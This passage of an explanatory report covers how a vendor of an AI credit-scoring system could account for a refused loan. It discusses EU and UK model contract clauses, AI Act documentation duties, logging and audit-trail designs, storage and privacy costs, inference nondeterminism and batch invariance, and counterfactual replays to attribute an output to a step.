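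In the pro-customer column, the vendor must provide, on request, information that lets the customer understand the logic behind an individual output and which features contributed most to the system's output. The pro-supplier column's entry for explainability is "n/a". According to a drafting note, the vendor may be unwilling to accept any such duty.

A credit product sold to dozens of banks is closer to the off-the-shelf case. Under pro-supplier terms, the vendor could decide whether the system records anything about its operation, and could update the system without telling the bank. If the vendor replaced the model, the bank might never learn that an earlier credit refusal came from a different version.

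The pro-customer text also may not guarantee explanations of individual decisions. Its drafting note says the part about features concerns "global explainability", meaning how the system behaves in general. The clause itself could be read as covering a single case too, so the bank should specify that it wants the factors for each applicant.

Another note overstates how hard it is to explain an individual output. It says that the weights of many trained models are too complex to interpret, and that nobody can trace an individual output back to its input. That would mean a vendor can't deliver on a promise to explain the logic of an individual output. But a vendor can test which facts mattered by varying the inputs, as AlMarri and colleagues did. This works even with a rented model, as long as the vendor can still run the version that produced the refusal. The pro-customer column has an optional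 clause for this, which requires the vendor to keep a set number of earlier versions and a log of the main differences between them.

These clauses also give the vendor a reason to keep records. If the system fails to log what the contract requires, or the vendor refuses reasonable access, an optional paragraph creates a presumption against the vendor on the point the missing record would have settled. The vendor can rebut the presumption, and the customer must still prove causation and loss. The EU template has no equivalent because it leaves liability to the main contract.

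### Do such clauses achieve anything?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who specialises in public procurement, doubts that either set gives buyers much protection. He called the 2023 EU clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" because they leave the real requirements to technical standards or to annexes that the parties must fill in. The annex on transparency measures, for example, was blank and still is. Vendors usually know far more about the technology than public buyers do, so he expects vendors to end up writing their own requirements. He also objected that the explanation clause focused on a technical account instead of one that fits the person's situation.

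In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells wrote that the 2025 update had not really changed the content of the clauses. This is fair for his main example, the article on accuracy and cybersecurity, but the explanation clause did change. It lost its only concrete minimum, which strengthens his case.

Sanchez-Graells criticises the British clauses in more detail in *More model contractual AI clauses*. He points out that they don't require a counterfactual explanation or say how the vendor should produce an explanation. For example, they don't settle whether a "post hoc" explanation, one constructed after the output exists, is good enough. Many duties also depend on "Good Industry Practice", which the parties have to define themselves, so a vendor can accept the pro-customer text and then make it nearly worthless with a weak definition. He would rather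 have an independent authority approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

Other sources are more favourable to the EU clauses. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, from the European Institute of Public Administration, calls the clauses and the AI Act "a much-needed framework", but adds that procurement officers still have to turn them into technical specifications. Wall treats the clauses as a set from which buyers can choose those that suit their risks, and advises vendors to work out which measures they can "honestly provide".

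These views are compatible with most of what Sanchez-Graells says. The template is a useful start for a large bank, which could use the blank transparency annex to require the vendor to rerun every contested refusal with altered inputs and report the results. But a small town buying its first AI system will probably leave the annex blank or copy in whatever the vendor proposes, and his criticism seems right for such buyers.

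### What model makers have to hand over

The EU template defines "data sets" as all those used to develop the system. According to a drafting note, its article on data presupposes that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to them. In the loan case, the data sets would include the trillions of tokens that another company used to train the language model. If the vendor signed the full list in Article 14 unchanged, it would be promising material it had never seen, and better drafting of the annexes would not solve that problem.

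The required technical documentation is more realistic. The vendor has to describe how it used or modified pre-trained systems from others, and on what licence terms. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) note in their introduction that a company reselling someone else's system is unlikely to promise its customers more than its supplier promised it.

Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers makers of general-purpose models, largely determines what the vendor does receive. Its duties have applied since August 2025, according to MHC's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2026), though makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The model maker has to prepare three documents.

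The most detailed documentation, described in Annex XI of the EU AI Act, goes to the AI Office and national authorities only on request. It covers the model's architecture and size, the training methods, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. It also describes how the maker obtained and selected the data and checked it for unsuitable sources and bias.

Vendors get a less detailed document under Annex XII. It covers the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs, what a vendor needs to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The documentation must also give vendors a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The model maker may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII does not require the reasons for the main design choices,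 so a vendor can tell the bank why it picked the model but may not be able to explain the maker's training decisions.

The third document is a public summary of the training content, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025. The maker names its large data sets and describes the rest by category, such as licensed, scraped, user-provided or synthetic data. For scraped websites, it lists the top 10% of domains by volume of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. The vendor could learn from the summary that the training data included a forum about personal debt, but not which posts were in there, let alone whether they made the model harsher towards people who have missed a payment.

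The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and also from July 2025, combines the contents of both annexes in a single Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to vendors. Companies that sign the code also agree to give vendors any further information that vendors need to understand the model's capabilities or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Before the code existed, the Society for Computers & Law had suggested five days for the Annex XII information.

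Makers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. They must still provide the public summary. A vendor that uses an exempt model has no right to the Annex XII document it would get with a rented closed model. But it can download the weights and experiment on them, which it could not do with a closed model.

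### What is still missing in the loan case

Suppose the vendor rents a closed model and its maker complies with Article 53 in full. The vendor would still lack most of what an investigation of the refusal needs:

| To investigate | Annex XII provides | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model processed the application | Release date, architecture, size | A record of the exact version and software that ran at that moment |
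| Why the output was "refuse" | Nothing about single outputs | The weights and the internal calculations |
| Whether earlier training played a part | Type, origin and curation of the data | The data, or a way to search them |
| Whether the result would recur | Technical requirements for using the model | A commitment to keep the old version available |

Article 25 of the Act could fill some of these gaps from December 2027. It requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance, which could include access to an old model version. However, the assistance only has to enable the vendor to meet its own obligations under the Act, and explaining an individual decision under Article 86 is the bank's obligation. Article 53 has the same limit, so a model maker can comply with both articles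 even if the bank lacks the information it needs to explain a decision.

The Society for Computers & Law proposes a clause that would partly fix this. The clause would require both the vendor and the customer to get their own suppliers to agree to provide all the information and technical access that each reasonably needs to comply with the Act. But it excludes intellectual property that the supplier has not otherwise licensed, and a model maker would surely invoke that exclusion for its weights. A small credit vendor also has little power to change a large AI company's standard terms.

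If the bank did without the vendor and used a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, it would itself count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. It would then owe the technical documentation as well as the explanation, and would still depend on the same model maker.

A vendor can promise to supply the material it controls, namely its system prompt, its fine-tuning data, and the text it sent to and received from the model. It can also promise to rerun the application with different figures for as long as the model maker keeps that version of the model running. It should not promise the original training data or an account of what happened inside the rented model.

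## Which records would a vendor have to keep?

To account for the refused loan, a vendor would need records of how it trained the model, how it configured the product that day, and what the system did with this application. Training records change only with a new model version, and configuration records change only when someone edits a setting, so the vendor can store each version once and refer to it by number. Output records grow with every application and cause most of the cost and nearly all of the privacy risk.

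### Training records

Training records should let an investigator trace the model that ran back to the data and choices that produced it. For the loan product, the vendor should record the exact version of the old loan files, their source and how it cleaned them. It should also keep the training code and the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose for training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and the vendor should record which earlier checkpoint each one came from.

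Many companies also train on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. That model's scores (the reward signal) then guide further training. Ojewale and colleagues would have vendors record where the ratings came from, the resulting data sets and reward models, and every training run that used them. If the raters had favoured caution towards people in debt, an investigator could find that in these records.

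Developers already publish some of this in model cards, short descriptions released with a model. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found that all ten cards it examined covered training or evaluation, including settings such as hyperparameters. The cards mostly neglected explainability. A model card also describes only one release, so it can't replace a record of changes.

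A vendor that rents its model can keep full training records only for its own fine-tuning. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues describe the same gap in training records for hiring systems in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which draws on work with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The vendor can at least record which release it rented, on what terms, and which of the maker's documents it relied on.

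### Configuration records

Configuration records cover the system prompt and every other setting, including the retrieval index, the searchable store of documents that the system may consult. The vendor has to keep every old version and note who changed what, when, and with whose approval. If an engineer lowered the debt limit in the prompt from 40% to 35% on a Friday evening as an emergency fix, the change record would show that Monday's refusals followed a rule nobody in the lending department had approved.

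Each output needs a link to the versions that produced it, because dates alone don't show which configuration was used for an applicant. Vendors often try a new version on a fraction of users first, so two people who apply in the same minute could have their applications processed with different prompts. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposal for automated compliance checks under the AI Act, lists the lack of this link as one of five kinds of logging gap.

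### One log entry for the refused loan

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards could require each log entry to contain the inputs, outputs, confidence, model version, data sources and tool calls. An entry that supports a later investigation also needs the random draws and what the loan officer did. For the applicant, it could look like this (all values are invented):

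| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, run 90551, 17 November 2026 |
| Model | Product version 4.2, fine-tuned checkpoint 31, hash of the weights |
| Configuration | Prompt template 17 (debt limit 40% of income), temperature 0.7, tool set 5, filter set 6, no retrieval index; approved 2 November by the bank's model-risk officer |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the serving software, chip type, number format |
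| Input form | €20,000 over 60 months; stated net income €3,200 a month; existing repayments €1,240 a month |
| Step 1, tool call | Credit report fetched at 10:42:07; full copy stored |
| Step 2, model call | Read three bank statements; noted net income of €2,900 |
| Step 3, calculation | 1,240 ÷ 2,900 = 42.8% |
| Step 4, model call | Full text sent to the model and full text returned |
| Randomness | Key from which the software derived each random draw; probabilities of the candidate tokens |
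| Output | 58% chance of full repayment; two sentences about high existing debts; "refuse" |
| Human review | Officer 214 opened the case at 11:05:10, did not open the statements, and refused the loan at 11:06:20 |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

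An investigator could start with the income figures in this entry. The applicant stated €3,200, but the system used €2,900. With the stated figure, the repayments come to 38.8% of income, which is below the 40% limit. The model may have misread a statement, or the applicant may have overstated their salary. The stored statements would show which happened, but the vendor would still have to test whether the lower figure caused the refusal.

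### Mahale's twelve requirements

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, sets out what a vendor would have to record so that someone could later establish which step of a multi-step system caused its output. The specification has four cumulative levels:

- **L0:** what vendors file under the AI Act, meaning technical documentation and logs in whatever detail the vendor chooses.
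- **L1:** an investigator can recover the steps behind an output and put them in order.
- **L2:** an investigator can rerun one step with a changed action while the rest of the run keeps its original randomness.
- **L3:** the records support a finding about causes that can withstand a hostile challenge.

Twelve requirements, R1 to R12, lead from L0 to L3:

| Level | What to record | Cost, according to Mahale |
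|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1: an identifier for the run, the order of steps, and which earlier output each step used | Low |
| L1 | R2: the type of each step, such as model call or tool call | Low |
| L1 | R3: every step's input and output, or a hash with the content still retrievable | Grows with use |
| L1 | R4: the rule that produces the final decision, which must not itself call a model | Low |
| L2 | R5: the key behind every random draw | Free at design time, impossible to add later |
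| L2 | R6: the probabilities from which the software drew each token | The highest |
| L2 | R7: model version, serving software and hardware | Low |
| L2 | R8: whether each tool only reads data or also changes something | Low |
| L2 | R9: outside data that a tool read, and when | Grows with use |
| L3 | R10: run records kept as long as the technical documentation | A policy choice |
| L3 | R11: one party responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds which part | A policy choice that needs other companies |
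| L3 | R12: whether each measured effect was positive or negative, and how often a derived figure was undefined | Low |

Many companies can reach L1 with existing tools. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one that installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records calls to language models. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," a team member said. L2 is much harder, and Mahale notes that no provision of the AI Act requires it. L2 matters because an investigator who reruns step 2 with the income of €3,200 wants to know what difference the salary made. If the later steps also draw new random numbers, the recommendation might change for that reason alone.

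R8 and R9 guard against more ordinary mistakes. A rerun shouldn't send the applicant a second refusal letter or use a credit report that the bureau has since corrected.

The loan product would have trouble with R4, because the language model itself writes the word "refuse". The vendor could have the model produce only the 58% figure and let ordinary code refuse everyone whose figure is below a fixed cut-off. That would be a good change anyway, because the bank could then read the rule. A vendor that rents its model would struggle more with R5 to R7, because the model maker controls the random draws, the token probabilities and the hardware.

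The specification is one author's proposal, and no vendor has tried to comply with it. Mahale reasoned out the costs without measuring them and checked the underlying methods only on small artificial examples. Mahale also writes that a complete record makes it possible to attribute an output to a cause but does not make the attribution accurate. Still, a company that runs its own model could sensibly adopt R5 before anyone has tested the rest, because R5 costs such a company almost nothing.

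### Approvals and the human decision

Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail covers a longer period than Mahale's reconstruction of one run, but in less detail. It is a single timeline from the choice of model through training, release and later incidents. Small programs inside the existing software record each event in a common format, with a time, an actor, and identifiers for the model, data set and deployment. People enter their own decisions in the same log, including approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements (for example, that the company holds a licence for its data).

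Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and a simple check detects the change. However, a vendor that controls the whole file could recompute the later hashes or delete the latest entries. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest digital signatures or sending hashes to an outside timestamping service.

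They built a small open-source version of this trail but did not test it in a working company. They acknowledge that it records the order of events but not which events caused others. By default it stores hashes of requests and responses instead of the text, so on its own it would not reveal the discrepancy in the applicant's income. A vendor that wants to answer both "who approved this version?" and "what did it do with my file?" needs the audit trail and something close to Mahale's L1.

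Neither design focuses on how the loan officer used the recommendation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. Its proposed log would record when authority passes between person and system, when someone actually exercises oversight, how people correct misunderstandings, and who is responsible for the final decision. The paper also claims that ordinary system logs are insufficient for Article 12 of the AI Act. That seems too strong, since Article 12 sets no minimum contents for a credit system's logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more convincingly that a bare log may satisfy part of the logging duty and still fail to show that effective human oversight was possible.

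The bank has its own reason to record the review. Whether the GDPR treats the refusal as an automated decision depends partly on whether the officer made a real choice. An officer who spent 70 seconds on the case without opening the statements probably didn't. Banks may not want to create such evidence, and officers may not want their employer to time them. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* logged which customer organisation used its system but not which person. It found that identifying the person would mean changing its login system and might conflict with privacy. A simpler record is probably enough for most cases. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit group, that asks for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

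### The draft European logging standard

The AI Act leaves the contents of most logs to technical standards, and the logging standard is still a draft. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent the draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. According to Mahale, the comment period ended on 20 August. CEN plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty begins for credit systems. If the European Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that vendors that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

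CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive comment round. Comments would then have to wait for the next version. If this applies to the logging draft, objections that its required logs record too little might not change the first edition.

The German standards institute, DIN (2026), sells this draft from €90.50, although Mahale writes that drafts at this stage are not public. CEN's free sample includes the definitions and the beginning of the requirements. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 narrowly. The logs must allow an authority or the vendor to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition by showing that version 4.2 assessed a consumer loan,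 even if it did not record why the system recommended refusal.

The vendor must also choose a level of traceability based on the harm the system could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the vendor has to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Later clauses list events to log for risk analysis, monitoring after sale and use by the deployer, with extra rules for remote biometric identification. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight.

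The logging draft relies on an international companion, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), which lists user requests and their outcomes among the events that trigger a log entry. The refused loan would therefore probably leave some trace. But the log contents described in *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association VDE, are mostly details of errors (codes, severity, retries and recovery steps), along with times and component identifiers. Little of that would apply to a refusal that the system produced without any software fault. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) noted that the companion had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished.

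The Act leaves the details of logging to a standard, but the Commission added none when it requested that standard. Mahale found that the Commission used only 32 words on logging, instructing the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. The full draft standard may still contain useful minimum contents for logs, but no binding text requires them.

### How much storage would this take?

Suppose the loan system handles 10,000 applications a day. The last step of each runs on 40 pages of text, at about 3,000 characters a page and one byte per character:

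40 × 3,000 bytes = 120 kB

The remaining steps, settings and human review add another 30 kB, bringing the entry to 150 kB. For settings that many cases share, the entry needs to record only a version number. At 10,000 entries a day, a year of records takes up 10,000 × 365 × 150 kB, or about 0.55 terabytes (TB), which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Token probabilities change the result completely. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens per application, including intermediate notes, and chooses each from a vocabulary of 100,000. At two bytes per probability, that makes:

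1,000 × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 200 MB per application

A compromise is to keep only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. With four bytes to identify each token and two for its probability, this adds 1,000 × 20 × 6 bytes, or 120 kB.

| What the vendor keeps | Per application | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, tool results and settings | 150 kB | 1.5 GB | 0.55 TB |
| The same, plus the 20 likeliest tokens | 270 kB | 2.7 GB | 0.99 TB |
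| The same text, plus all token probabilities | about 200 MB | about 2 TB | about 730 TB |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one year's basic logs costs about $130 a year, and storing the full version costs about $175,000 a year. After ten years without deletion, the full version would cost around $1.75 million a year. These figures exclude backups, security and the staff who run the system.

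Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not keeping the basic log, though it is a good reason not to keep every probability. According to Mahale, a vendor without the probabilities can still estimate what each step contributed, but less precisely. A vendor that has the weights may also be able to recompute the probabilities when someone complains, if the old software and hardware still give the same results.

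### Reasons not to keep everything

Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The log entry for the loan contains three bank statements, which might reveal a medical bill, a donation to a church or a union subscription. Mahale's R10 would have the vendor keep run records for as long as the technical documentation, which the AI Act sets at ten years. At 10,000 applications a day, the archive would grow to 36.5 million files over those ten years. Mahale acknowledges that this raises a question about GDPR storage limits but does not analyse it.

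R10 addresses a real problem, since an applicant may complain after a log kept for only six months is gone. But keeping everyone's bank statements for ten years is more than that problem requires. The draft standard's rule for irreversible harm seems a better model, because it ties retention to the time people need to discover the harm. For a refused loan, the vendor could keep the full entry until the period for complaints and legal claims ends, and longer if the applicant has complained.

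Involving more companies adds to the risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that people's right to access their data becomes harder to honour when several companies process it and have no shared way to combine their records. The bank, the vendor and the model maker may each hold a copy of the applicant's statements, so an attacker could steal them from any of the three.

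Courts can override a company's deletion rules, as one did in a copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The order also covered business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. A vendor that had sent loan applications through that interface could therefore have had its applicants' data preserved for an unrelated copyright case.

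OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. In October the parties agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and future data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

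The publishers had a fair point, because nobody can examine a deleted conversation. But a vendor that promises to delete its logs after six months can't guarantee that a court will let it. The safest way to protect an applicant's bank statements is to leave them out of the log, but that also removes the evidence of a misread salary.

### Hashes, sealed storage and sampling

A vendor can reduce the risk by keeping only a hash of each document. If the bank still has the statements, anyone can hash them again and confirm that the system received those exact files, but no one can recover deleted statements from the hash. A hash of something short, such as a monthly income, also offers little secrecy, since an attacker can try every plausible figure until one matches. Adding a long secret number before hashing prevents this, but then someone has to keep that number safe.

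Sealed storage keeps the full text encrypted. The bank and an independent trustee could each hold half of the key, so neither could read an entry alone, and the system could log every time an entry is opened. Destroying the key when the retention period ends makes the text unreadable. Sealed storage preserves the evidence until then, but a court can still order both parties to open the archive, and losing either half of the key makes the text unreadable early.

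Sampling means keeping full records for only some cases. Storing all token probabilities for 1% of applications would take about 7.3 TB a year instead of 730 TB. The vendor could use such a sample to study general patterns, such as whether the system treats self-employed people more harshly, much as the publishers could use 20 million conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. But the sample would leave out 99 out of 100 refused applicants. *ComplianceAtlas* counts logging by sample alone as a compliance gap, so a vendor should sample only the data that takes up the most space, such as token probabilities, and keep a basic entry for every applicant.

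## Can an output be reproduced and its causes tested?

To show that a factor caused an output, an investigator changes that factor and runs the case again. For the refused loan, the vendor can rerun the application with the stated income of €3,200 instead of the €2,900 that the system used. If the system then recommends approval, but still recommends refusal when the unaltered file is rerun, the lower figure looks like the cause. Language models don't reliably reproduce an output from the same input, even with randomness switched off.

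### Why the same file can give different answers

A model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Horace He tested this in September 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

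The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the next two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, 1,000 + 4 again rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 makes 8. Adding those two results gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does so many additions that small discrepancies like this are common.

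The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server, because it processes several requests together in a batch to use its chips efficiently. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone, the software may split the sum between two processors, each of which adds one pair. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each processor to compute whole sums, adding from left to right. The applicant's file can therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even though no data from the other requests enters the calculation.

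Thinking Machines Lab found that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because the server's load varies. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab ran the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got identical results.

A rounding difference can change a token only if two candidates are almost equally likely. It could not directly turn a "refuse" with 60% probability into an "approve". But if the model first writes notes on the bank statements, one different word in those notes changes the text it uses to generate everything that follows.

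*Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) measured how often server load affects a model's final answer. When Qwen3-30B solved 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Loan files may be more or less sensitive than maths problems, but at the 2.5% rate, a system that handles 10,000 applications a day would make about 250 recommendations that could depend on how busy the server was.

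### What does it cost to get the same answer every time?

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. The software runs more slowly, however, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. When Thinking Machines Lab tested a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, which the lab then reduced to 42.

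Others soon reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this lowered the overhead from about 61.5% to 34%. Zhao and colleagues kept most of the fast software and padded each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model writes its answer. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant ones.

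In November 2026 Xin and colleagues cut the slowdown to 4–17% per token by fixing only the few settings through which the batch affects the arithmetic. In the same tests, the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant software for both training and running its model, with minimal loss of speed. Batch invariance isn't routine everywhere yet, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta feature.

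A vendor that runs its own model can therefore hardly use a 17% delay as an excuse, especially for loan decisions, where nobody would notice it. A vendor that rents a model depends on what the model maker offers. OpenAI lets customers set a seed, a number from which the software derives its random draws, but its *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort". The company may also change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported server configuration match.

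Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether a rented model would reproduce its output when sent identical requests with the same seed. None of the four calls they could compare returned the same text, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. Four calls are very few, and the service may have ignored the seed, but a vendor in the same position would also not know whether the seed had been used.

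### What else has to stay the same?

Batch invariance makes outputs reproducible only within one installation, because a different chip or software version can round differently, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips can significantly alter a model's responses even at temperature zero. The problem is worst for models that write out long reasoning, because an early difference has more text in which to grow. A vendor that wants exact replays for several years would have to keep the old hardware and software or be able to rent them.

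The model may also become unavailable. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email that a customer posted on the company's forum, lists 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several model versions dated March 2025, about 16 months earlier. After a shutdown, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for the model through its standard interface. If the loan product had used one of these versions and an applicant refused in June had complained in August, the vendor could not have rerun the case through that interface. A vendor that uses a downloadable model can avoid this problem by storing the weights.

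Outside data changes too, so a replay has to use the stored copy of the credit report. Even then, it can use the wrong data without anyone noticing. In one test environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a saved database, but the software silently kept using the version in its memory.

They found a less obvious problem with random numbers. In another test environment, where tools sometimes failed at random, they saved 24 half-finished runs, restored them and let them continue. The restored files were identical to the saved ones, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original runs when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that position as well, all 24 matched.

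Five restored copies of the same run always agreed with each other, so a vendor that compared replays only with each other, and not with the original run, would have missed the error. The test involved no language model. The differences never changed the final result of a task, but a vendor could not assume that similar differences would leave a loan recommendation unchanged.

### One exact repeat or a hundred approximate ones?

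An exact repeat reproduces the original output token for token. If the vendor changes nothing and gets the same refusal, it has good evidence that the log is complete and that the recorded version produced the output, but it has not yet shown what caused the refusal. If it then raises only the income, keeps the same random draws and gets an approval, it can say that the original run would have ended in approval with the higher income.

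If an exact repeat is impossible, the vendor can run each version of the file many times and compare the results. Suppose 60 of 100 runs end in refusal with an income of €2,900, and 15 of 100 with €3,200. The lower figure then raised the chance of refusal by about 45 percentage points. At most 15 of the 60 refusals would also have happened with the higher figure, so at least 45 of them, or 75%, would have been approvals. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the lower figure caused this applicant's refusal.

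Repeated runs also show how much chance contributed to the refusal. An exact repeat can't show this, because it would end in refusal every time and make the result look inevitable. Vendors should do both if they can. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who makes a causal claim to state which kind of repeat it depends on and to report how closely unaltered replays matched the original.

Reusing the original random draws after the text has changed can select different tokens, even if most of the probability stays where it was. To pick a token, the software can give each candidate a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and then draw a number to see which segment it falls in. Suppose there are ten candidates with 10% each, and the higher income moves the last candidate's 10% to the first. The segments in between all shift by one place, so a draw of 0.25 now selects the second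 candidate instead of the third. The same draw selects the same token only 10% of the time, although 90% of the probability has not moved.

Mahale recommends a method that picks the original token as often as the two sets of probabilities allow, which would be 90% of the time here. This requires the probabilities from the original run, which is one reason to store them. In simulations where 18% of the probability moved between tokens, the method kept the original token 82% of the time. Simply reusing the random number kept it 63% of the time with 32 candidate tokens and 0.4% of the time with 100,000, which is about the size of a real model's vocabulary. Mahale used artificial probabilities, so the figures would differ for a real model.

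### Which of four steps was decisive?

The loan system works in several steps, so the vendor may also want to know which of them led to the refusal. It could ask another language model to read the log and name the step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best such judge found the right step only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reader of a log still can't reliably tell a step that caused the failure from one that merely came before it. A rerun can test whether a step caused the failure, though the result depends on how the investigator handles randomness in the later steps.

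Mahale shows this with an invented system of four steps, here called A to D. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

| Step | How it gets its value | Original run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1 with equal chance; no influence on the outcome | 0 |
| B | Retrieves information; 0 or 1 with equal chance | 1 |
| C | 0 or 1 with equal chance; no influence on the outcome | 1 |
| D | Acts on B's result; copies it 90% of the time, reverses it 10% of the time | 1 |

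The 90% is the system's "fidelity", or 0.9. The outcome is half B's value plus half D's:

outcome = 0.5 × B + 0.5 × D

The first 0.5 is B's "direct weight". B also affects the outcome indirectly, because D usually copies B. In the loan case, B could be the step that reads the bank statements and D the step that writes the recommendation. The original outcome was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

To score a step, the investigator keeps everything before it, draws its value again, and lets the later steps run. The score is the average new outcome minus the original outcome of 1. Suppose first that all the later steps use fresh randomness:

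- **A:** B comes later, so it is drawn again and averages 0.5. D then also averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The average outcome is 0.5, and A's score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50.
- **B:** Drawing B again gives the same averages, so its score is also −0.50.
- **C:** B stays at 1. D runs again and is 1 in 90% of cases, so the average outcome is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The score is −0.05.
- **D:** The calculation is the same as for C, and the score is −0.05.

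A has no influence, yet it gets the same score as the decisive step B because it is credited with B's new draw. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this system, so more repeats would not separate them.

Now suppose that the later steps reuse their original random draws. In the original run, D's draw made it copy B, so it will copy B again:

- **A:** B keeps its original draw and stays at 1, and D copies it. The outcome is still 1, so the score is 0.
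- **B:** Half the time the new value is 1, D copies it, and the outcome is 1. The other half it is 0, D copies that, and the outcome is 0. The average is 0.5, and the score is −0.50.
- **C:** B and D both stay at 1, so the score is 0.
- **D:** This step itself gets a new draw, so the average outcome is again 0.95 and the score is −0.05.

Only the steps that matter now have a score other than zero.

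### When the decisive step scores zero

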